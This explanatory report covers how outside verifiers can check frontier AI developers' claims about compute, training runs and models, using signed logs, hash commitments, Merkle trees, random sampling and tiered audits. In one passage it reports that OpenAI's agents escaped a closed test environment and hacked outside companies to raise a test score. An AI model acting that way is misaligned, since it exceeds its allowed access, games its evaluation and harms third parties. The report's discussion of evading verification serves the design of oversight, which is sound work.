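# Trusted Records and Shared Evidence for Third-Party Verification of Advanced AI Development

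## What does third-party verification of AI development have to establish?

In third-party verification of AI development, an outside party checks a developer's claims about its own work, such as how much computing power it used, which models it produced, and what tests those models underwent before release. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do comparable jobs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes verification from assessment. Assessment measures a system's performance or possible effects on society, while verification checks whether the system meets a stated requirement. For example, given a dataset and a model, a verifier might try to confirm or refute the claim that the developer trained the model on that dataset.

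The terms *prover* and *verifier* come from computer security. The prover is the party whose work is examined, such as a company, or a state together with its companies. The verifier examines that work, and may be an auditor, a regulator or another state. A *claim* is a statement precise enough to be true or false ("this cluster trained no model between March and June"). A *record* is any trace of events that helps to test a claim, such as a log, a meter reading or a saved copy of a model. Most records of AI development sit on the prover's own machines, where the prover can edit them. The verifier therefore wants a *trusted record*, which it can rely on without trusting whoever made it.

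### The computing behind a model

Developers build and run large AI models on *accelerators*, chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. A cluster is a set of accelerators wired together, sometimes more than a hundred thousand, and a data centre is the facility that houses one or more clusters.

A model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its *weights*. *Training* sets these numbers. A program feeds the model data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this many times. Developers save the weights at intervals in case something crashes, and each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. *Inference* is the use of the weights after training, for example to answer a question or write a program. Verification is difficult in large part because the same accelerators can do both jobs, so a verifier who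 finds a data centre learns little about what goes on in it.

The unit of computing work is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in training, so 10,000 of them need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

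The concern is what models do, but many of their properties are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends computing as one of the most promising places to start. Training frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, requires computing, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters can be detected because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Suppliers can also withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. The Board adds that computing is easy to quantify and that its supply is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered accounting for other inputs instead, but concluded that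 electricity has too many other uses and that data and algorithms take up too little physical space.

Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when deployed on a smaller scale. The approach also weakens if dangerous capabilities come to need less computing, because more actors will then be able to break a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification regime can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification's role as overseeing the frontier, so that others have time to prepare defences before new capabilities spread.

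### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Disclosures by the leading developers have increased interest in AI verification, but few people work on it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, optimistically estimates that barely fifty people worldwide work on the technical side.

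Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports two disclosures by AI developers. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Between these disclosures, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic also said there that it expected to slow or pause frontier development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The following week, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI's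 chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate such a slowdown.

On July 28, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers argue that developers may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competitive pressure keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version of the page lists 1,171 names, including Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. By early August, the list had more than 1,300.

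The request comes from employees and commits no company to anything, although Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signers ask for the means to slow down but do not yet ask anyone to do so.

Those means include verification because developers face the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. Two developers may both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. A promise to slow down can change this only if each developer can see whether the other is keeping it, because then each can make its own restraint conditional on the other's.

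Fist and colleagues accept the letter's case for better verification tools, but they point out that its signers give no specific justification for their claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies. A government that wanted a reliable international agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, and they think "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. Better verification would allow narrower agreements that stop only the most dangerous work.

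### Three settings, three levels of distrust

How good a record has to be depends on who is checking whom.

In the mildest case, a company faces an auditor or a regulator. The company has secrets to protect and may not be fully truthful, but it is subject to a legal system that can demand documents, protect whistleblowers and punish lies. Fist and colleagues think the threat of these legal powers may be enough to make domestic enforcement feasible now, without new technology. But the technical basis for it is thin. Ansari compared the EU's rules, a US executive order that is no longer in force and the UK's voluntary scheme, and found that all three relied on computing figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for rating how much an auditor's conclusions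 depend on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice, and at the fourth the auditor can rule out deception on any significant matter. They judge that the top two levels are not yet achievable, for both technical and organisational reasons.

Competing companies pose a harder problem because each is both prover and verifier. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued on September 3, 2026 by five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, calls on developers to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify independently. The one-page statement does not specify a method of verification. No laboratory will let a rival read its training logs, since they contain the methods that give it an edge. An intermediary, whether a person or a technical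 system, therefore has to examine enough evidence to judge compliance and share only its conclusion with the rivals. Companies also have a stronger incentive to cheat than in an ordinary audit because, as Anthropic observes, whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead.

No court has authority over rival states, and a state that wants to cheat can use its intelligence services and pressure the companies that build and run its data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building verification into the chips, starting from the premise that an entity trusted by all the major powers, such as a neutral inspector, would be extremely difficult to find or create. But each side will look for secret backdoors in any hardware the other supplies. The experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief disagreed widely about whether mechanisms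 inside the hardware could work for this purpose. The most optimistic expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

Ansari argues that equipment that reveals tampering may be enough, even against a state, where tamper-proof equipment may be unattainable. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards work on much the same basis. This seems right, but it assumes that the verifier can inspect the equipment afterwards and that somebody acts on the findings.

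### Four tasks

The same four tasks come up in all three settings. Baker and colleagues derive them from a simple arrangement in which the prover first declares, under confidentiality protections, which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them, including the weights, data and code. These declarations may be false, may truthfully describe a breach of the rules, may omit work done on a declared cluster, or may omit an entire cluster.

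Suppose a rule forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without prior approval, and a developer declares one cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

*Declared uses are described accurately.* Suppose a developer reports a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and submits the resulting model. The verifier has to establish that this run, using the declared code and data, produced that model. A dishonest developer might have used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reported a smaller run, or recorded part of the training as customer inference. One way to check is to rerun a random sample of the declared work. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of selecting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would catch misreporting in one record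 out of a thousand with 96% probability, however many records there are. This calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it, and that the developer cannot rewrite a record after learning which ones the verifier has picked.

*Declared uses obey the rules.* A developer may honestly declare a run that breaks the rules, such as one of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with no approval on file, and hope that nobody notices. Checking for this is mostly arithmetic. Training a standard model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data, so training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the limit. But the result can depend on how the rules define a run. If the developer trains the last checkpoint for another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it has done either two lawful runs or one unlawful run. Ansari mentions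 other ways around a threshold: further training of a finished model, training a new model on an old one's outputs, and spreading the work across reporting boundaries.

Verification has to establish that declared clusters do nothing undeclared. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, 100,000 accelerators can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days. If the developer's declarations for the quarter add up to 2 × 10²⁶, the remaining 1.1 × 10²⁶ is enough for a forbidden run, so the verifier needs evidence that the chips were idle. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Cankaya and colleagues approach the same task with a device that fingerprints all traffic into and out of the data centre. A secret run could still take place inside, but its results could not leave through the monitored cables without being recorded.

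*No undeclared clusters exist.* Even perfect records from the declared cluster mean little if the developer has another one that nobody knows about. With 10,000 hidden accelerators, the developer could reach the limit in about 290 days. Evidence of hidden clusters has to come from outside the declared sites, through chip sales, satellite images or informants. How much capacity could go undetected by all these sources is a separate problem.

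A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest task. If the verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time, a rational cheater would build the hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues note one exception, where a prover combines small violations. It could do half of a forbidden run in the spare hours of a declared cluster and the other half at a hidden site, with neither half big enough to attract attention. They propose a margin of safety, such as setting the threshold for each task at half that of the overall rule.

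Some claims don't require all four tasks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples that a pacing agreement might use: that certain computers perform only inference, that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed certain tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification equipment and has an interest in demand for it, but the examples are useful because each concerns identified machines or an identified run. A developer can support such a claim with records of that activity, without a search of the rest of the world. But the claim "We trained nothing else" is true only if the record is complete, so verifying it also requires the two tasks that deal with undeclared computing.

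Even if a verifier completes all four tasks perfectly, the result shows only that the developer followed the rule, not that the rule made anyone safer. A developer with better algorithms might produce a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still comply, while a harmless model trained with twice as much compute waits for approval. Baker and colleagues say it takes a separate analysis to determine whether a limit on operations, or a maximum score on a test for dangerous abilities, addresses the policy concern behind it, and that the available tests are limited. Thresholds also become outdated; Ansari points out that the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP figure is fixed while frontier training compute keeps growing, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Because compliance does not establish safety, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors both check the company's claims and judge its practices against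 outside standards.

### Four tools from cryptography and hardware

In each of the four tasks, the prover may have to show something about data it does not want to hand over. Most proposals use some mix of four tools.

A *hash commitment* fixes data at a point in time without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in one common version. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Suppose a developer sends its auditor the hash of its training log on January 31. In June the auditor gets the log and computes the hash again. If the two strings match, this is the log that existed in January. If an outsider could guess the log's contents, the developer adds a long random number before hashing, so that the auditor can't discover them early by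 hashing likely candidates. The commitment prevents the developer from changing the log later without being detected, but it doesn't show that the log was accurate in January.

A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The holder uses the key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A power meter in a data centre could sign every reading it sends. If the operator changed a reading from nine megawatts to six before it reached the verifier, the signature would fail the check. The operator might still route some of the current around the meter or extract its key, so how much a verifier can trust a signature depends largely on how well the signing device is physically protected.

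A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, out of reach of the machine's owner. Chip makers sell the feature as confidential computing. An auditor could use it to run secret test questions about biological weapons on a developer's secret model weights. Both parties inspect the testing program in advance, then send in their material encrypted. The hardware runs the program, releases only the score, and signs a statement, called an *attestation*, that this exact program produced it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined tested private data from several organisations in this way. Harack considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against the United States or China, because its designers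 did not build it to withstand a great power determined to break in.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple example, a prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, are different. The verifier holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or leaves them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether he swapped them. Someone who could not tell the balls apart would guess right half the time, and would be right in all twenty of twenty rounds only about once in a million tries. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Similarly, a developer that has committed to its training log could prove that the operations recorded in it total less than 10²⁶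 without revealing the log. The proof covers only the committed log, so the total excludes any run that was not recorded there.

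## Which records are needed, and what makes a record trustworthy?

Somebody has to make a record before a developer can commit to it or prove anything about it. Baker and colleagues propose declarations covering chips, computing work, weights, data and code. Checking a model's behaviour as well would require records of how people use the model, how it performed in tests and which safeguards apply to it.

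| Record | Who makes it | Claim it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership and location | The owner, with sales records from suppliers and counts by inspectors | The developer has this many chips at these sites | What the chips do, and whether it has others |
| Workload log | The data centre's scheduling software, perhaps backed by power meters | These chips ran these jobs for this long | That each job was what its label says, and that every job has an entry |
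| Training history (code, data, checkpoints) | The developer's training software | This run produced this model | That no undeclared model helped, for example by generating the data |
| Model identity | The developer, by hashing the weights, or a chip that attests to them | The model in use is the one that passed the tests | How the model behaves, and which tools it can use |
| Inference traffic | The software that serves the model, or a network tap | These answers came from the declared model | What the cluster computed but never sent out |
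| Evaluation results | The developer or an outside tester | The model got this score on this test | How it behaves elsewhere, and whether the developer discarded worse scores |
| Safeguard changes and incidents | Engineers, managers and monitoring software | This filter was on until this date, when this manager approved its removal | Incidents that nobody noticed or wrote down |

Even recording where chips are is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two methods. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Alternatively, each chip can exchange signed messages with servers around the world, and the response times indicate roughly where it is. The remote method avoids an inspection visit, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear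 to be somewhere else.

A verifier learns more by comparing records with each other. If the hash of the weights at the end of the training history matches the hashes in the evaluation report and the serving log, then the developer trained, tested and released the same model. A verifier can also check workload logs against chip counts. 100,000 accelerators provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and the log should account for nearly all of them.

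*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was answering that day, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved them. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and is often hard to join together. The paper proposes that every tool send its events to one log, using shared identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, and that managers enter their approvals and waivers in the same log.

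The hash of the weights can also identify too little of an AI system, because it doesn't cover the system's tools. An AI agent approved for writing and testing code might later acquire a web browser from a plugin marketplace without any change to its weights or their hash. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) therefore proposes including the agent's full list of tools in its certified identity, so that any new tool invalidates the certificate until a person approves it.

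### Five properties

Suppose a data centre's log has an entry stating that job 4127 ran customer inference on 8,000 chips for six hours. A verifier who wants to rely on it has five separate things to establish:

- *Origin*: the entry came from this data centre's scheduling system.
- *Accuracy*: the job really was customer inference.
- *Completeness*: no other job ran without leaving an entry.
- *Integrity*: nobody has changed the entry since.
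- *Availability*: if the verifier asks in two years, the operator can still produce the entry and the data behind it.

Records managers work with a similar list. According to the Digital Curation Centre, the international standard ISO 15489 is meant to preserve the authenticity, reliability, usability and integrity of records. It doesn't list completeness separately, but completeness matters a great deal when the record keeper may gain by leaving records out.

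Cryptography works well for establishing a log entry's origin and integrity. A signature ties the entry to the holder of a key, and a hash exposes any later change, provided that someone other than the operator has a copy of the hash. Ojewale and colleagues published a small program that links log entries in a *hash chain*, where each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Anyone who alters entry 50 breaks the chain from that point on. But an operator with the only copy of the log can alter entry 50, recompute all the later hashes, and pass the program's check with the forged log. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) also notes that an operator could regenerate its logs after training and leave no sign of it. The remedy is for the operator to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals.

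A record can carry a valid signature and still be false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a hash-chained training ledger, acknowledges that the ledger establishes only the integrity of the records and not the correctness of the training behind them. To check whether an entry is true, the verifier needs independent evidence of the event, such as power-meter readings, an inspector's observations or the results of re-running the job. Attestation also helps, because the report of what ran comes from the hardware rather than the operator, but the verifier then has to trust the hardware.

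*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using protected hardware to produce a signed record for each grant application. An outsider can check that the signature is genuine, that the approved model, scoring guide and prompt were loaded, that nobody changed the output, that the model read the file the applicant submitted, and that the timestamp predates any dispute. These checks cover origin and integrity, and part of accuracy. They would not show whether the agency had run the evaluation several times and kept the result it preferred.

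That last problem is completeness. Ojewale and colleagues write that when an auditor replays a hash chain, the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log". The chain shows that nobody has cut an entry out of the middle, but an event that was never logged leaves no gap. Evidence of omission has to come from elsewhere, such as chip-hours that the logged work doesn't account for.

Availability depends mostly on storage and on the prover's willingness to cooperate. Nobody can recover data from its hash, so a prover that loses the data can no longer answer questions about it. Storage is affordable even for large volumes. For 100,000 accelerators serving customers at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a year's output at up to 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

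Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because inference records contain customers' prompts, and some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing retained. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small customers, letting large ones keep their own logs, or deleting records after a few days if no discrepancy appears. Another option is to store only a random sample, but the prover must not be able to influence which records are chosen. If the rule were to keep every record whose hash falls in a certain range, a prover could make tiny changes to a record until the hash fell where the prover wanted. Baker and colleagues think it is more feasible for the verifier to pick the sample while seeing only the hashes.

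The parties also need to agree in advance on what a missing record means. Otherwise a prover could avoid any unwelcome request by reporting a disk failure. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding something.

### Committing to many records at once

A cluster may produce billions of records a year, and sending a separate hash of each to the verifier would be clumsy. A *Merkle tree* combines them into one hash. With eight records, it works like this:

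1. The developer hashes each record, which gives eight hashes, H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and so on, which leaves four hashes.
3. It pairs these in the same way to get H1234 and H5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is the *root*, which the developer sends to the verifier.

Months later, the verifier asks for record 3. The developer hands it over with H4, H12 and H5678. The verifier hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678 to get a root. If this matches the root from months ago, the verifier knows that record 3 was in the original set and has not changed, without having seen the other seven records.

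Eight records took three extra hashes because the tree has three levels above the records. In general, n records take log₂ n extra hashes, so a million take about 20 and a billion about 30. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

The developer sends the root to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. This shows that the records existed by then, but they could be older, so a developer could still prepare a false history well in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply a value that the developer has to use in the computation, because results that depend on the value can't be older than it is. Longer intervals between roots also give the developer more time to rewrite a record unnoticed, up to 24 hours with one root a day.

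The verifier should choose which records to challenge only after the developer has committed to them. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays an outside provider to train a model and worries that the provider will skip some of the work. The company first publishes the starting model, the data and the training settings. The provider trains the model, saves evidence at regular intervals and posts commitments to that evidence. A random draw then selects the intervals that a committee will re-execute. A provider that knew the draw in advance could do those intervals honestly and skip the rest.

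In one test, saving evidence every 2,000 training steps instead of at every step cut storage and transmission by a factor of 1,996, but each re-execution then covers more steps. The design does not keep the provider's data private during a dispute. A frontier developer would be very unlikely to accept that, so the re-execution would have to take place in a protected facility.

Developers need to record which prompts produced the inference traffic covered by each hash. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 network packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. One hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the developer has to look up both prompts and send them to a secure facility, which must reproduce exactly those 150 packets.

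The number of packets per hash is a compromise. Hashing each packet separately would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year at the 100,000-accelerator cluster, while checking a single hash of a month's traffic would require the facility to recompute the whole month. Very small batches also leak information. If a hash covers one token in an otherwise predictable packet, the verifier can try each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary until one produces the same hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per message, or a hash that covers many packets.

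### What random checks can find

The earlier formula for random checks takes only a few steps to derive. If a fraction p of the records are false, one drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and k drawn independently are all sound with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of finding at least one false record is whatever remains:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p × k, the number of false records that the verifier can expect to draw. In the earlier example of 3,200 checks and one false record in a thousand, that number is 3.2. The chance of detection falls quickly as false records become rarer:

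| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | about 3 million |

The bottom row assumes that the verifier may draw the same record twice. If the log holds a million records and the verifier never repeats one, 950,000 checks are enough, but that is still 95% of the log.

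A log can therefore pass an audit and still contain false records. Zhou rearranges the formula to bound the fraction of records that could be false after n checks have found none. At a confidence level of 1 − α, that fraction is at most 1 − α^(1/n). For 3,200 clean checks and 95% confidence, this is 0.094%, so a log of a million records could still contain more than 900 false ones.

Whether that matters depends on how many records a violation affects. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, whose cluster could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter, disguised a forbidden run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP as customer inference. If each record covers an equal amount of computing, about 35% of the records would be false, and ten random checks would find at least one of them with 99% probability, so sampling is well suited to violations that use a lot of computing.

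Random checking is poorly suited to catching a violation that appears in only one record, such as a falsified test for dangerous capabilities or a single transfer of the finished weights to a hidden site. Among a million records, 3,200 random checks would miss that record 99.7% of the time. Penalties can't easily make up for such a low chance of detection. Su and colleagues have the provider put down a deposit, which it forfeits if an audit fails, and assume that it acts to maximise its expected payoff. At a 0.3% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times what the provider stood to gain by cheating, and no deposit will cover 300 times the value of a lead in AI.

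The verifier should check every record of this kind, which is practical because there are few evaluations, release approvals and safeguard changes. Checking every record is harder when the developer can hide the decisive one among routine ones, for example by logging the transfer of weights as ordinary traffic. The verifier then needs an automatic test that takes little computation, so that it can run on everything. Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about developers that splice checkpoints from different training runs and present them as one run. Only the interval at the join is false, so re-executing 100 random intervals from a history of 10,000 would find it 1% of the time. They therefore prefer tests that take little computation and can be run on every interval.

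Checks can miss false records and reject accurate ones. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the chance that 3,200 checks detect misreporting in 0.1% of records falls from 96% to 80%. Accurate records can fail because different chips round numbers slightly differently. When Su and colleagues varied the training settings and the verifier's chips, their test wrongly rejected an average of 0.055% of honestly reported intervals. At that rate, 3,200 checks would produce about two false alarms, compared with about three real detections if 0.1% of the records were false and no check missed one. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

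### Attempts at a standard format

Several people have proposed standard formats for AI records through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Individuals can post proposals there as Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless somebody renews them. Posting a draft does not mean that the IETF has adopted it.

The draft closest to a general register of AI systems is by Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, dated August 16, 2026 and due to expire on February 17, 2027. It defines five types of record:

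- a description of each AI system in use, including its purpose, the underlying model and the degree of human oversight;
- a notice of each later event, such as an evaluation, an incident or a suspension;
- a regular statement of what the register covers;
- a note that the company has erased some information;
- a response that discloses chosen fields to a named party.

The company hashes every field separately, each with its own random number, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It can then show a customer which regions process the customer's data while keeping the other confidential fields hidden. Whoever runs the register has to timestamp its latest hash at least daily and deposit a copy with an independent archive, so the design addresses availability as well as integrity. But erasure reduces availability, because the company destroys a field's text and random number and leaves only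 the hash. An auditor can see that the field existed and has not changed, but can never read it.

Reilly writes that "Registers cannot detect a determined liar," but they can record when the lie was told and who told it. To address omissions, he says the register's operator should sign a statement at least once a quarter describing which parts of the business the register covers, how the operator looks for unregistered systems and where it knows of gaps. An unregistered system would then contradict a signed statement. To find one, auditors would still have to compare the register with outside evidence, such as payments to AI suppliers.

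Other drafts take different approaches to omission. Hillier's *AI Governance Verified* (2026) compares a company's declared inventory of AI systems with detected use, and grades the company's governance as "Documented", "Operational" or "Adversarial-ready". A draft by Flores, also posted at the IETF, would have providers attach a cryptographic seal to each answer from a model and declare publicly whether they seal every answer. If a provider has declared that it does, an unsealed answer is evidence against it. The *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, which dates from January 2026 and was due to expire in July, sets requirements for recording automated decisions using existing security tools, without a new protocol.

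Reilly's format would be more useful to a company's customers and regulators than to a verifier of computing limits. It describes systems in service and has no fields for chips, training runs or operations performed. It also forbids prompts and outputs in the register, even as hashes, to protect the people who wrote them, but a verifier would need those hashes to challenge inference traffic. Reilly expects the most likely failure to be people mistaking a verified register for proof that a system is well governed, and he asks software makers not to display words like "compliant" or "safe" when a record passes its checks.

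## What can outside auditors see today?

Outside auditors today see roughly what a developer agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few evaluators had more access. Government institutes in the US and the UK tested some models before release, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. But even the better evaluations covered a system at only one point in time, under contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without letting the evaluators examine them again.

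### What a full audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole company, not only its best-known model. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with the company's systems and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each risk, the auditor would look at the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company divides it among projects, and how the company makes decisions.

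They want this breadth because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. Suppose a developer's public chatbot passes every test. The developer may also run an internal model, which the auditor never saw, with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Its engineers may loosen a filter a month after the audit, so that customers no longer use the system that passed. Or the servers that store the chatbot's weights may be poorly defended, and a thief who copies the weights can run them without any filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

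An audit this broad needs a lot of material that companies do not publish. The auditor needs versions of the model with the safeguards switched off, since only these show what it could do if the safeguards failed. It also needs records of computing use, incident reports, internal risk assessments and meeting minutes, and it has to interview staff about matters that nobody wrote down. The auditor's private test questions have to stay hidden from the company, which could otherwise train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

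### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels describe how much of this an auditor has seen, and therefore how far others can rely on the auditor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues made the following estimates in January 2026. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain, and their dates for levels 2 to 4 assume new investment.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | When feasible |
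|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
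| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; detailed computing accounts; any system, process or decision it asks about | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion; compromised chips | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, attestation by the hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

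An auditor can check the claim "We trained no undisclosed model above 10²⁶ FLOP this year" more thoroughly at each higher level. At level 1, it largely takes the company's word. At level 2, it can compare the claim with samples of the logs. This may expose careless record-keeping, but the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is trying to deceive it. At level 3, it could report that the company's computing accounts rule out such a run, provided the monitoring behind them works. Only at level 4 could it report this even if the company were willing to tamper with the monitoring, and it should also be able to detect fairly small hidden runs.

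Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They connect level 4 with arms control and possible US-China agreements. So the level they considered feasible in January can't support the kind of claim that a pacing agreement between distrustful parties would depend on. It can still reveal many problems at a company that is honest but careless, such as safety filters that don't work or policies that its own documents contradict.

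### What binds the companies

The newest commitments are American and voluntary. On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

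1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

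The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on December 3 after its AI task force met with the companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

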